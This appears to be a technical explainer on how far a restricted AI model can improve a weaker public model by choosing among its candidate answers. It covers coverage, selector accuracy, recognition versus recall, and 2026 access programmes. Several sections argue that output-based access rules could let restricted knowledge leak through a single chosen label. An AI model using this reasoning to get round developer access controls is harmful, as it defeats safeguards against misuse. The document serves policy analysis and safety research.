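# How much a restricted AI model can improve a weaker model by choosing among its answers

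## What does it mean for a restricted model to choose a weaker model's answers?

AI developers now withhold some models, or some of a model's abilities, from the public, while anyone can use less capable models. The smallest way a stronger model can help a weaker one is by selection. The weaker model writes several answers to a question, and the stronger model only picks which one to keep.

Suppose someone asks a small, free model what year a ferry first crossed a Norwegian fjord. The model learned this fact only faintly in training, if at all, and over four attempts it gives four dates: (A) 1887, (B) 1894, (C) 1902 and (D) 1911. The person then shows the question and the four dates to a much stronger model, which replies "B". If the ferry did start running in 1894, the person now has a correct date that the stronger model never wrote. The letter identifies a date only for someone who has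 the list. If the true date were 1898, the stronger model could not have given it by choosing a letter.

A single example cannot show how much such letters improve a weaker model's results across many factual and expert questions when the public cannot use the stronger model.

### Roles and measures

The *weaker model* is the less capable, freely usable model. It writes N answers to the same question, called *candidates*, and the *selector* picks one. The selector can be a *restricted model*, meaning a model or capability that its developer offers only to approved users or blocks for the public. It can also be a public model, the weaker model itself on a second reading, or a majority vote, which picks the most common answer. The questions are *open-ended*, meaning the answer is free text and the examiner supplies no options. Choosing among the candidates is still like taking a multiple-choice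 test, except that the weaker model wrote the options and may have left out the right one.

The stronger model contributes less when it chooses an answer than when it writes or reviews one. When it answers, it writes the date itself, and when it reviews the four dates, its comments can contain anything, including "none of these, it was 1898". When it chooses, it returns only a label, so the weaker model writes every word of the final answer. The stronger model may work out the answer for itself before it replies, but that work can affect what the user sees only through the label.

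The weaker model does not change either. In distillation, a developer trains one model on a stronger model's outputs, and the trained model keeps what it gains. Selection improves only the answer the person receives, so the restricted model has to choose again for the next question.

In a made-up example with 100 questions, the weaker model gets 30 right when it answers each question once, and the restricted model gets 70 right working alone. When the weaker model writes four candidate answers per question, at least one is correct for 50 of the questions. The restricted model, as selector, picks a correct candidate for 40 of those 50, and the best public selector does so for 37.

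| Term | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Share of questions for which at least one candidate is correct | 50% |
| Selection accuracy | How often the selector picks a correct candidate when one is present | 40 of 50, or 80% |
| Oracle selection | A perfect selector, whose score equals coverage | 50% |
| Selection uplift | Accuracy with a selector minus the weaker model's accuracy with a single answer | 40 − 30 = 10 points |
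| Marginal uplift | Accuracy with the restricted selector minus accuracy with the best selector anyone can use | 40 − 37 = 3 points |
| Gap recovered | Selection uplift divided by the difference between the two models working alone | 10 ÷ 40 = 25% |

Coverage is the ceiling for any selector, however capable, which is why the restricted model's own 70% is out of reach here.

### What "restricted" means in late 2026

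Developers release some restricted models only to a short list of customers. In April 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which made Claude Mythos Preview, then its most capable model, available to organisations that secure critical software. According to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), the aim was to let defenders find and fix flaws before similar models became generally available or reached attackers. The programme grew from about 50 members to roughly 200, as Tolomia (2026) reported in *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners*. A general release would have needed stronger safeguards against misuse of the model's cyber abilities. Anthropic acknowledged in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had built them.

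In June 2026 the US government became involved in choosing the customers. On June 9 Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted, for those who already had Mythos Preview. Within days it took both offline to comply with a directive from President Trump that barred foreign nationals from using them. AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) reports that on June 26 the government let Mythos 5 return to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, while Fable 5 stayed offline. On the same day OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 Sol to roughly 20 customers that the administration had approved.

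Neither of those June restrictions on the general public lasted. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol more widely in July and now lists it among its earlier models, which are available with standard safeguards to users without special approval. Fable is also available again and has reached version 5.2. Whether a finding is about a restricted selector therefore depends on its date, since GPT-5.6 Sol was restricted in late June but public a few weeks later.

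The list of withheld models has grown again as companies restrict newer ones. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities* (Fried, 2026) reported in September that OpenAI planned to release its Astra model broadly but keep the strongest cybersecurity features for a small group of testers. In November, OpenAI offered a specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, to a few approved security customers, with wider access to follow (Shao, 2026, *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*). At the end of that month, OpenAI still required a separate approval for it. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported on November 30 that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development. While the pause lasts, any stronger model Anthropic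 finishes will be restricted.

Developers also sort users into tiers by verifying who they are. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program had a single level of access until October 6, 2026, when Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) introduced three. The terms now in force are in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*:

- Defense Access covers work such as incident response, malware analysis and checking reported vulnerabilities. Individuals may apply as well as organisations.
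- Red Team Access covers authorised penetration testing, in which a team attacks a system with its owner's permission, and the development of exploits. Only organisations may apply, with up to 75 approved users each.
- Specialized Access covers authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids and interbank transfers. An organisation may have up to 25 approved users, and Anthropic reviews each application in collaboration with the US government.

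All three tiers give access to the Mythos models, including the recent Mythos 5.2. Project Glasswing is now in effect part of this scheme. Under the October terms of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, Glasswing members move to Specialized Access and need no new approval for current models. OpenAI runs a similar scheme, Daybreak, which admits individuals to its Blue tier but only organisations to its Red tier. Google has the Fairwind Program, which Shao reports lets vetted defenders use the Gemini 4 Argon model without its cyber guardrails.

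In other cases the model is public but barred from answering on a whole subject. Anthropic's Fable models run automated checks, called classifiers, on every user request, and the system normally hands flagged requests to a less capable model. At launch this applied to certain requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and distillation, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Biology was the most restricted. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that the company deliberately launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. It expected this to frustrate legitimate users, but accepted that because misuse in biology could be catastrophic.

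This last arrangement is the closest real counterpart to the ferry example. A person with a blocked question receives a weaker model's answer, while the same service also runs a stronger model that could judge it. The arrangement also fits the subject better than the cyber programmes do, because much of their work involves long tasks, such as finding a flaw and building an exploit for it. A score on factual and expert questions measures little of the ability to do such tasks.

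How a model is restricted also affects what it could add as a selector. Anthropic says Fable 5 made its Mythos-class model broadly available with dual-use cyber work blocked. On subjects that aren't blocked, such as ferries, a public selector should therefore be about as good as the restricted one, and marginal uplift should be close to zero. OpenAI trains its Cyber models to have more specialised skill as well as to refuse less, so GPT-6 Cyber might recognise good answers that no public model would.

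### Why one letter matters to access rules

Developers pay close attention to a model's output when they decide who can have access and how. When Anthropic widened access to Mythos 5 in August 2026, it argued that the risk is greatest when users have direct access and can try to steer the model towards harm. It judged the risk "much lower" when users can receive only specific outputs, such as a patch or a security alert. The Cyber Verification Program applies the same idea. A security firm may use the models on behalf of customers who receive only finished work that the firm's staff have reviewed, and who never prompt the model or see its raw output. In October, Anthropic was not yet reviewing applications for products built on the models, but it now accepts them for defensive products whose customers can neither direct the model nor see its raw output.

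In the ferry example, a single letter, a far smaller output than a patch, was enough to give the user a fact that the weaker model could not reliably supply. Judging risk by how much text a model returns, or by whether that text contains dangerous detail, would make a selector seem nearly harmless. If selection often has this effect on expert questions in a closed subject, a rule about outputs will let through some of what it is meant to block.

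That worry applies to only some of the existing rules, mostly those that grade outputs, which developers have been using to reach more customers. *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, distinguishes detection, which examines a model's inputs and outputs, from access controls, which govern who may use a model and which capabilities they may reach. A selector's output is tiny, but its input includes the question and all the candidate answers. Anthropic runs its Fable checks on every user request, so they cover a question in a closed subject however short the reply would be. A customer who supplies both the question and the candidates also comes close to directing the model, which the rule for defensive products forbids. Some access controls apply regardless of how much the model writes. OpenAI bars Daybreak users from passing access on to outsiders, whether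 by resale, proxying or embedding it in a product, and Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* forbids partners to share or sell access.

### Three questions that need separate answers

Selection uplift measures whether the score rises at all. In the invented example, the score rises by 10 points. Some increase would be unsurprising, since a selector only has to do better than picking a candidate answer at random.

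A harder test, and the one relevant to restricting access, is whether the restricted model raises the score more than a public selector would. Anyone could have gained 7 of those 10 points by asking a public model to choose, so withholding the restricted model prevents only the other 3. Reporting only the 10-point gain would make the restriction seem more than three times as effective as it is.

We can't tell from any score whether the rise matters for harm. Knowing the right year for a ferry crossing is of little consequence, and a person with a few more correct answers to expert questions may still lack the skill, materials or judgement to use them. But a single correct answer could also remove the obstacle that had stopped someone.

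No published experiment appears to compare a restricted frontier model with a public model at choosing among a weaker public model's answers to open-ended questions. This may be partly because only a developer or its approved customers could run one, and the cyber programmes admit customers for security work. The closest evidence comes mainly from experiments in which a public model, or a model trained for the purpose, judges another model's answers. These experiments can show whether a selector much more capable than the weaker model produces a large selection uplift. They provide only indirect evidence about marginal uplift, by comparing stronger and weaker selectors on the same answers, because the stronger selector is usually one that anyone could have used.

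## What limits how much a selector can add?

A person ends up with a correct answer only if the weaker model writes one and the selector then picks it. Accuracy with a selector is therefore a product:

accuracy with a selector = coverage × selection accuracy

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) uses the same product to plan how many candidates to generate and how much checking to do.

Coverage depends only on the weaker model. Say it answers a particular question correctly with probability p on each try, and the tries are independent, so that one answer has no influence on the next. All N candidates are then wrong with probability (1 − p)ᴺ, which gives:

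coverage of that question = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

Each extra candidate adds less than the one before, since it matters only if all the earlier ones were wrong. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) solves the formula for N, which rises quickly as questions get harder. For a 95% chance that at least one candidate is correct, N must be 29 when p is 0.1 and 299 when p is 0.01.

When p is zero, no number of tries is enough. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues, 2026) calls such cases blind spots and proves that coverage levels off at the share of questions where p is above zero. A language model gives almost any string of words some tiny probability, so p is seldom exactly zero, but with only eight candidates, a p of one in a million is practically as bad. A tiny p doesn't always mean that the model lacks the fact. *Inside-Out* (2025) documents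 cases in which a model's internal workings fully encode the right answer, yet the model is very unlikely to write it even once in repeated tries.

### One hundred questions

The formula shows what determines coverage. In this hypothetical set of 100 questions, the weaker model has an even chance of answering correctly on 40, a slim chance on 30 and no chance on the other 30.

| Questions | p | Expected correct with one answer | Expected covered by eight candidates |
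|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.5 | 20 | 39.8 |
| 30 | 0.1 | 3 | 17.1 |
| 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All 100 | | 23 | 56.9 |

The weaker model scores 23% with one answer per question, and its coverage with eight candidates is about 57%. Choosing among the eight raises the score to about 46% with a restricted selector that has 80% selection accuracy, or about 37% with a public selector that has 65%. The restricted model's selection uplift is therefore about 23 points over a single answer, and its marginal uplift is about 8.5 points over the public selector.

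If the restricted model scores 80% when it answers the questions itself, it is 57 points ahead of the weaker model, and selection recovers about 40% of that gap. Even a perfect selector would recover only about 60% of it with eight candidates. Sunkaraneni and colleagues calculate the recovery rate differently, dividing the uplift by the gain a perfect selector would have made from the same candidates. On that measure the restricted selector here recovers 66%, but it still closes only about 40% of the gap between the two models.

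Selection accuracy should also be compared with that of picking a candidate at random. Random picking scores 23%, the same as a single answer, which corresponds to a selection accuracy of 40%.

Marginal uplift is coverage multiplied by the difference between the two selection accuracies, or 57% of 15 points here. A perfect selector would score 57% on these candidates and the public selector already scores 37%, so no restricted model could add more than 20 points. Anyone with the candidates, a public selector and an answer key can calculate this ceiling without access to the restricted model.

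### Why real candidates do worse than the formula

The most common mistake is to put an average p into the formula. The weaker model's average p in the example is 0.23, which would give coverage of 88% after eight tries, but the true coverage is 57%. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* gives a more extreme case, in which p is 1 for half the questions and 0 for the rest. Two candidates per question cover half the questions, but the formula predicts three quarters if it uses the average p of 0.5. Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *When More Sampling Hurts* that using the average always overestimates coverage when questions differ in difficulty.

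The error is large in practice. Iyengar reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, solves competition mathematics problems 27% of the time on average. Ten tries would give 96% coverage if every problem were equally hard. With the success rates measured on each problem, coverage is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

The formula works better for individual questions. Bay and Yearick examined records of an even smaller Llama model that tried each of 500 mathematics problems 256 times, in five separate sessions. The model's success rate on each problem varied between sessions by little more than chance would produce. This result applies to answers that the model writes from scratch each time. If a model lists eight answers in one reply, the tries are no longer independent, because earlier answers can influence later ones.

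Fresh candidates still repeat one another. In the same records, the 256 answers to a typical problem amounted to only about 13 distinct ones, on a count that gives rare answers little weight. At least one answer was correct for 88% of the problems, but the most common answer was correct for only 45%. In the extreme case, which *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls a self-consistent error, 15 sampled answers all agree with the model's default answer and all are wrong, so a selector has no correct answer to choose.

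Repeated mistakes can also be persuasive. Iyengar found that, of 11,015 wrong answers to mathematics problems, a third were each accepted by at least six of eight AI judges. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that different models tend to make the same errors, especially when the models are accurate or come from the same developer. So if a service hands blocked questions to a smaller model from the same company, the restricted model may share some of the misconceptions it would have to catch.

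Shared errors also limit how far a person can improve a poor selector by asking it repeatedly, because a judge that wrongly prefers an answer once tends to prefer it again. Sunkaraneni and colleagues prove that repetition can turn any consistent advantage in comparing a good candidate with a bad one, however small, into reliable selection, but their proof assumes independent judgments. Under that assumption, their bound implies that a judge that is right 60% of the time would be wrong less than 2% of the time if it compared the same pair 201 times and the majority decided.

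Iyengar tested this by replacing one judge's verdict with the majority verdict of nine. This made almost no difference on the mathematics problems, where many wrong answers fooled most judges. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, it added 4.8 points with 64 candidates per question. On some subjects, a panel of public judges may therefore compete better with a restricted selector than any single public judge could.

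### How much one choice can convey

The selector replies with the label of one of N candidates. This label carries at most log₂ N bits, where a bit is the information in the answer to a yes/no question when both answers are equally likely. The limit is two bits for four candidates and three for eight.

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) proves this limit for choosing among several trained versions of a model, and the argument also applies to choosing among answers. The list and the label together determine the chosen answer, so anything that answer reveals about the selector's knowledge beyond what the list reveals must come through the label.

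The ferry question from the opening shows how much information each model supplies. If the crossing could have started in any year from 1800 to 1999, naming the year takes about 7.6 bits. The stronger model's reply, "B", carries at most two bits, and the weaker model supplied the rest by narrowing 200 years to four. If the weaker model had listed all 200 years instead, coverage would have been complete without any knowledge of the ferry, and the stronger model's choice would have supplied the entire answer.

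In practice, this limit means that choosing among N candidates can multiply the chance of any particular answer by at most N, because the selector can only pick an answer that is among them. If the weaker model gives an answer once in a thousand tries, a selector with eight candidates can deliver it at most eight times in a thousand. The average shift is smaller. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) examines a standard formula for how far selection moves the results away from the weaker model's usual answers, ln N − (N − 1)/N, which comes to about 1.7 bits for eight candidates.

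None of this limits how much accuracy can improve. *Probe with Participation Trophies* points out that one bit can decide between a perfect candidate and a useless one. In the 100-question example, the restricted selector doubles the score while sending at most 300 bits in total.

The label often carries less than the maximum. If the eight candidates contain only two different answers, the label conveys at most one useful bit. If anyone could have predicted the choice from the list, for example because it is the most common answer, the label conveys almost nothing. The limit applies only to the label, so a selector reveals more if it also scores every candidate or answers a series of yes/no questions.

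### Answers that are better or worse

Many expert questions have no single right answer. For example, eight explanations of why a bridge failed may all be partly correct, and the selector has to choose the best one. Coverage is of little use for such questions, but a simple model of graded quality gives a formula for the expected gain.

Let G be a candidate's true quality, measured in standard deviations above or below the weaker model's average answer to that question. Let P be the score the selector gives it, on the same kind of scale. If both follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ, then:

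G = ρP + √(1 − ρ²) × Z

Z is noise that has nothing to do with the score. The selector picks the candidate with the highest P. Since it chooses without seeing Z, the noise in the chosen candidate still averages zero, and only the first term is left:

expected gain = ρ × expected maximum of N normal draws

*Proof-Carrying Cognition* (Reddy M and Karmakar, 2026) gives this proof. The expected maximum is 0.56 for two draws, 1.03 for four, 1.42 for eight and 2.51 for a hundred, so each doubling of the list adds less than the one before.

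Suppose examiners mark the bridge explanations, and the marks for the weaker model's answers have a standard deviation of 10 points. A perfect selector choosing among eight answers raises the mark by 14.2 points on average. A restricted selector whose scores have a correlation of 0.8 with the examiners' marks raises it by 11.4 points, and a public selector with a correlation of 0.5 raises it by 7.1, so the marginal uplift is 4.3 points.

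The public selector can make up that difference by choosing from more candidates, about 54 instead of eight in this model. Reddy M and Karmakar also derive a simpler formula for very large N, which gives a figure near 200, but they warn that it greatly overstates the number needed at practical sizes. If generating extra candidates takes almost no resources, restricting the better selector mostly means that more candidates are needed to reach a given quality.

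The correlation has to hold among answers to the same question, because a selector can look accurate across a whole test just by giving high scores on easy questions, where most candidates are good anyway. In data on software repair, Iyengar found that an AI judge separated good candidates from bad ones less well within a task than in the pooled data.

Real scores don't follow the normal model closely either. In one of Reddy M and Karmakar's artificial tests, a selector with a correlation of about 0.5 achieved only 32% of a perfect selector's result with 4,096 candidates. Real AI judges, with a correlation of about 0.12, achieved 74% with 32 candidates, because they were good at recognising the best ones even though their scores matched quality poorly overall. Better judges still gained more from selection in every test, so the formula is a reasonable guide to which selector will do better,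 but it predicts the number of points gained poorly.

### When more candidates mislead the selector

On right-or-wrong questions, selection accuracy usually falls as the list of candidates grows, because every new batch brings more wrong answers that might pass for right ones. This makes it harder for the public selector to catch up by using a longer list. In the 100-question example, 64 candidates would raise coverage to 70%. The public selector would then score 45.5%, the same as the restricted selector with eight candidates, but only if it kept its 65% selection accuracy.

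Suppose a selector accepts 90% of correct candidates and 20% of wrong ones, then picks at random from those it accepted. On a question where p is 0.1, a hundred candidates include about 10 correct ones and 90 wrong ones. The selector accepts about 9 of the correct ones and 18 of the wrong ones, so only a third of the accepted candidates are correct. A thousand candidates would give the same proportion. Iyengar derives this ceiling for the general case. Over the 100 questions, such a selector scores about 42% with eight candidates and can't reach 43% with any number of candidates, while coverage keeps rising to 70%.

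On that hard question, rejecting more wrong candidates would help more than accepting more correct ones. If the selector accepted 10% of wrong candidates instead of 20%, the ceiling would rise from a third to a half. If it accepted every correct candidate but still accepted 20% of wrong ones, the ceiling would rise only to 36%. In *Verify to Amplify*, Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2026) make a related point about checking the steps of an argument. A system can build on a wrong step once it has accepted it, but if it rejects a right step, it can ask the generator to try again.

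With a majority vote, extra candidates can also lower accuracy. Suppose the weaker model dates the ferry correctly 30% of the time but gives one particular wrong year 40% of the time. As the list grows, the wrong year becomes more likely to win the vote and accuracy falls towards zero, even though just eight candidates would include the right year 94% of the time. Bay and Yearick show that this happens on every question where the most common answer is wrong. Across a set of questions, these losses offset gains elsewhere, and overall accuracy levels off. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) reported that majority votes and models trained to score answers both stopped improving before 100 samples, while coverage eventually passed 95%.

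Selectors that score candidates can go wrong in a similar way. A longer list is more likely to contain an answer that exploits a flaw in the scoring, and choosing the top score picks out that answer. In the normal model this only slows the gain. With a correlation of 0.5, for example, true quality rises half as fast as the winning score. *The random analyst* (2026) studies the same effect in statistics, where researchers may try many analyses and report the one that scores best. A large enough search can amplify even a tiny link between the score and the error, although this takes an extremely large number of independent analyses.

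Adding candidates lowers quality only if the selector gives its highest scores to bad answers. Reddy M and Karmakar produced this decline with short computer programs, using a selector that judged each program by surface features and never ran it. The average true score of its picks started at 0.08, peaked with about 512 candidates and fell to 0.10 with 2,048. With a selector that ran the programs, the average rose to 0.83. In a larger version of the test, the flawed selector's results levelled off instead of falling.

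Reddy M and Karmakar also tested real AI judges on programming problems. As the number of candidate answers grew, the weaker judge fell further behind a perfect selector, while a stronger judge fell behind significantly less. If that pattern extends to factual and expert questions, a comparison with only a few candidates could understate the restricted selector's advantage for someone who can generate hundreds.

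## Is recognising a correct fact easier for a model than recalling it?

A selector can check four solutions to a mathematics problem by redoing the steps, and four computer programs by running them. Four dates for a ferry crossing include no steps to check, so the selector must have learned the date in training or infer it from something else it learned. If it has learned that the ferry's pier opened in 1890, it can rule out 1887, but 1894, 1902 and 1911 all remain plausible.

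Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, expected checking to add little on factual questions for this reason. For contrast, they had models from Alibaba's Qwen-2 family check their own solutions to small sudoku puzzles, which can be verified by applying the rules. The largest model solved about 9% of the puzzles, and discarding the solutions it judged wrong raised accuracy by 17 percentage points. The smaller models did not improve, so even a mechanical check takes some ability.

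People often recognise a name they could not have recalled, and some evidence suggests that language models do too. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it when given the passage leading up to it, and as recalled only if the model usually answered each of four questions about it correctly. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95–98% of the facts, but without reasoning first they failed to recall 26–34%. Obscure facts were the hardest to recall. Gemini 3 Pro recalled 85% of its stored facts from the most-read pages and 63% of those from the least-read.

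Backward questions give the clearest sign that a model can recognise a fact it fails to recall. A model may know where the band Oasis played its first gig, yet fail to name the famous band that played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. GPT-5 recalled 83% of stored facts when asked forwards and 74% when asked backwards. When Calderon and colleagues offered the right answer alongside three plausible wrong ones, backward questions were no harder than forward ones for any of the 13 models tested.

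### Teaching models invented facts

Nobody outside the companies that train commercial models knows how often a given fact appeared in the training data. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, avoided this problem by inventing 150 facts, such as that Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. They wrote ten sentences stating each fact and used them to train eight open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that hold what a model has learned). Each additional pass through the sentences increased a model's exposure to the facts.

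After each pass, they tested recall ("What is the cure for Blue Striped Axzazari disease?") and recognition ("Is Hoibalbali the cure?"). The recognition score also depended on rejecting wrong answers. They asked each yes/no question in two opposite wordings, so a model couldn't score well just by agreeing. The training sentences contained no questions of either kind.

All eight models learned to recognise the facts before they could recall them. At some stages, recognition was well above chance while recall was close to zero. Further passes closed the gap in most models, but Phi-4 Mini, one of the smallest, still had one when training ended.

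Recognition also lasted longer than recall. When Davidson and colleagues then trained the models on about 1,000 unrelated sentences, recall of the invented facts collapsed, while recognition declined gradually and then levelled off, at a higher level in the larger models. A selector may therefore still recognise a fact that later training has made hard to recall.

After training on sentences that changed a fact they had already learned, the models recalled the new answer but accepted both the old and the new answer as correct. A selector in this state could not reliably choose between an up-to-date candidate and an outdated one.

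### Real facts, and how much is guessing

Davidson and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in commercial models, using press coverage as a stand-in for exposure. They asked about three kinds of facts from 2002 to 2024: closing values of the S&P 500 share index, which the press covers heavily; basketball scores, which get less coverage; and winning lottery numbers, which get very little. For the oldest and least-covered events, models could neither recall nor recognise the answer. With more coverage they could recognise it but not recall it, and with still more they could do both, though they never managed both for lottery numbers.

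Basketball games from around 2013 fell in the middle. GPT 5.4 recalled the score half the time, accepted the true score 80% of the time and rejected a false one 88% of the time. Suppose two people disagree about a score and one of them is right. If the model's two judgments are independent, it accepts only the true score in 70% of disputes, only the false one in about 2%, both in 10% and neither in 18%.

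Those numbers overstate recognition's advantage over recall, because guessing gets 50% on a yes/no test but almost nothing when the model has to produce a basketball score. A fairer comparison is with a hypothetical model that answers yes/no questions correctly whenever it can recall the fact and flips a coin when it can't. For the 2013 games, that model would score 75%, and GPT 5.4 averaged 84%. The 9-point difference is how much recognition adds beyond recall, and each figure used to calculate it has a margin of error of 5 to 7 points.

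The difference nearly disappears across all three subjects and all years. The first two columns below are the published results at low reasoning effort, and the third is the coin-flip comparison.

| Model | Recalls the fact | Judges yes/no correctly | Recall plus coin flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65% | 83% | 82.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62% | 82% | 81% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 36% | 67% | 68% |
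| GPT 5.4 | 45% | 73% | 72.5% |
| GPT 5.4 mini | 30% | 63% | 65% |
| GPT 5.4 nano | 0% | 39% | 50% |

On average, these models recognised few facts that they couldn't recall. The evidence that recognition is easier comes from subjects with middling coverage and from the invented facts, which the models recognised more often than guessing would explain, despite recalling almost none of them.

### Why an earlier test found no gain

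This also helps explain a result that seems to contradict *The Future of Facts*. Song and colleagues gave four Qwen-2 models 3,610 items from Natural Questions, a set of questions that people typed into Google. Each model wrote 128 answers per question, rated every answer and discarded those it rated poorly. Before this step, 41% of the largest model's answers were right. Discarding answers never raised a model's accuracy by as much as one percentage point, and sometimes lowered it slightly.

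Davidson and colleagues suggest that the models had encountered these facts often enough for recall to catch up with recognition. That can't be the whole explanation, because the largest model was still wrong more often than right. More likely, the models had learned many of the facts either well or not at all, with few in between, and filtering can't help much in either case.

The wrong answers also differed between the two experiments. Song's models judged their own mistakes. A model that writes "1887" because its training loosely linked that year to the ferry will probably also rate 1887 as plausible, since the answer and the rating come from the same faulty memory. Davidson and colleagues invented the wrong answers, for instance by changing a basketball score by up to ten points. In a separate test on pop charts, they found that plausible errors are harder to reject. Models were less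 likely to accept a random song from the top ten than one that had held the same chart position a week earlier or later.

A restricted selector is in a better position than Song's self-checking models, because it judges another model's mistakes and may have learned facts that the weaker model did not. When Song and colleagues had one model check another's answers, the gain was larger when the checker was more capable and the writer less capable. But those tests used mathematics, and the Natural Questions result covers only models checking their own answers. Davidson and colleagues did not test choosing among several candidates.

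### A second model's surprise

Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, come closer to this arrangement by using one model to detect another's factual errors. As a language model reads text, it assigns a probability to each next token, a word or piece of a word. Gorbett and Jana had one model answer a question, then gave the question and answer to a second model and measured how improbable it found the answer. For an answer of T tokens with probabilities p₁ to p_T:

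surprise = exp(−(log p₁ + … + log p_T) ÷ T)

The second model scores the first model's answer without writing any text itself. For a one-token answer, the surprise is 1 divided by the probability the second model gave that token, so a probability of one half gives a surprise of 2 and a probability of one in a thousand gives 1,000. In one example, Llama-3-8B wrongly answers that the United States entered the Second World War in 1942, and Qwen2.5-7B gives "1942" a low probability.

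They formed pairs from seven small models with between 270 million and 8 billion parameters. The second model was always at least as accurate as the first. The tests used up to 2,000 questions each from several sets, including TriviaQA, a collection of open-ended trivia questions, and MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. The score is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer looks more suspect than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. These are averages over pairs whose accuracies differed by more than 5 points:

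| Warning sign | TriviaQA from memory | TriviaQA with a passage to read | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second model's surprise at the answer | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| Second model's answer differs | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| Second model, asked if the answer is correct, doubts it | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| First model's own uncertainty | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.59 |
| First model's answers vary over ten tries | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.61 |

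On trivia answered from memory, the task closest to the ferry question, how improbable an answer was under the second model predicted its correctness no better than the first model's own uncertainty did. Comparing the answer with the second model's own answer worked slightly better. Asking the second model whether the answer was correct barely beat guessing, though models this small are a poor guide to how a frontier model would respond to the same question.

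A more capable second model helped on trivia but not on MMLU. For TriviaQA, Gorbett and Jana report an average of 0.78 for pairs with a large gap in accuracy and 0.59 for pairs with a small one, figures that match their results for the version with a passage to read. The effect was weaker when models answered from memory alone, where the seven pairs with the widest gaps averaged 0.78 and the seven with the narrowest averaged 0.74. On MMLU, the size of the gap made no measurable difference, and a model of similar size from another family often worked well because it made different mistakes.

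The method failed when both models lacked the same knowledge. When given a passage to read, Mistral-7B and Qwen-7B differed by only one point in accuracy, and judging Mistral's answers by how low a probability Qwen assigned them scored 0.42, worse than guessing.

All of these scores compare answers to different questions. The first model's uncertainty indicates that a question is hard, but it doesn't help a selector choose among four dates for the same ferry. A second model's surprise differs from one date to the next, so a selector could use it to choose, but Gorbett and Jana measured it for only one answer per question and did not try this.

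### When every candidate is wrong

In the earlier example of 100 questions, coverage was 57%, so all eight candidates were wrong on the other 43. A selector that has to return a letter gives the user a wrong answer to each of those 43 questions, and the user can't tell from the letter that the answer is wrong. The selector therefore also needs a "none of these" option.

Some leading models would probably use that option far more than others. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how often a model guesses instead of declining to answer when it can't answer a factual question correctly. Its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put the rate at 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol in November. Its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gave late-October rates of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon (then released only to selected users) and 4%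 for Gemini 4 Argon. The comparison is not exact because the OpenAI and Anthropic models ran at maximum effort and the Google models at high effort.

A model that knows a lot can still guess when it doesn't know an answer. On the same test, Artificial Analysis found that only Claude Fable 5.2 answered more questions correctly than GPT-6.2 Astra. A developer's most knowledgeable model could therefore be good at picking the right date from a list but poor at noticing when the list doesn't include it.

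Suppose the restricted selector in the 100-question example guesses at these rates when no candidate is correct, and otherwise performs as before. It still gives about 46 correct answers, but the number of wrong answers changes a lot.

| How often the selector guesses when all candidates are wrong | Wrong answers delivered | Share of delivered answers that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| Always (no "none of these" option) | 54 | 46% |
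| 59% | 37 | 55% |
| 11% | 16 | 74% |
| 4% | 13 | 78% |

Adding a "none of these" option doesn't improve accuracy as this reference measures it, because "none of these" is not a correct answer. It does make the answers the restricted model chooses more trustworthy, and when the model picks "none of these", the user knows to generate more candidates. That could eventually help on questions the weaker model has a slim chance of answering correctly.

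The rates in the table may be too optimistic because they come from models writing answers rather than judging a list. Davidson and colleagues found that the GPT 5.4 models and Gemini 3.1 Pro often declined to recall a fact when the question was hard, but no model declined a yes/no question. More reasoning did not reliably make models stricter. When GPT 5.4 mini went from low to medium reasoning effort, it accepted 91% of true statements, up from 71%, but rejected only 43% of false ones, down from 54%.

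Judging candidates one at a time also gives the selector more chances to accept a false one. GPT 5.4 accepted 12% of false scores for the 2013 basketball games. If its judgments were independent, it would accept at least one of eight different false scores 64% of the time. Asking a second selector to confirm the choice helps less when both tend to make the same mistakes. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash both accepted the same false basketball score in 17% of cases, more than twice as often as they would have if their errors were unrelated.

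### Which facts should gain

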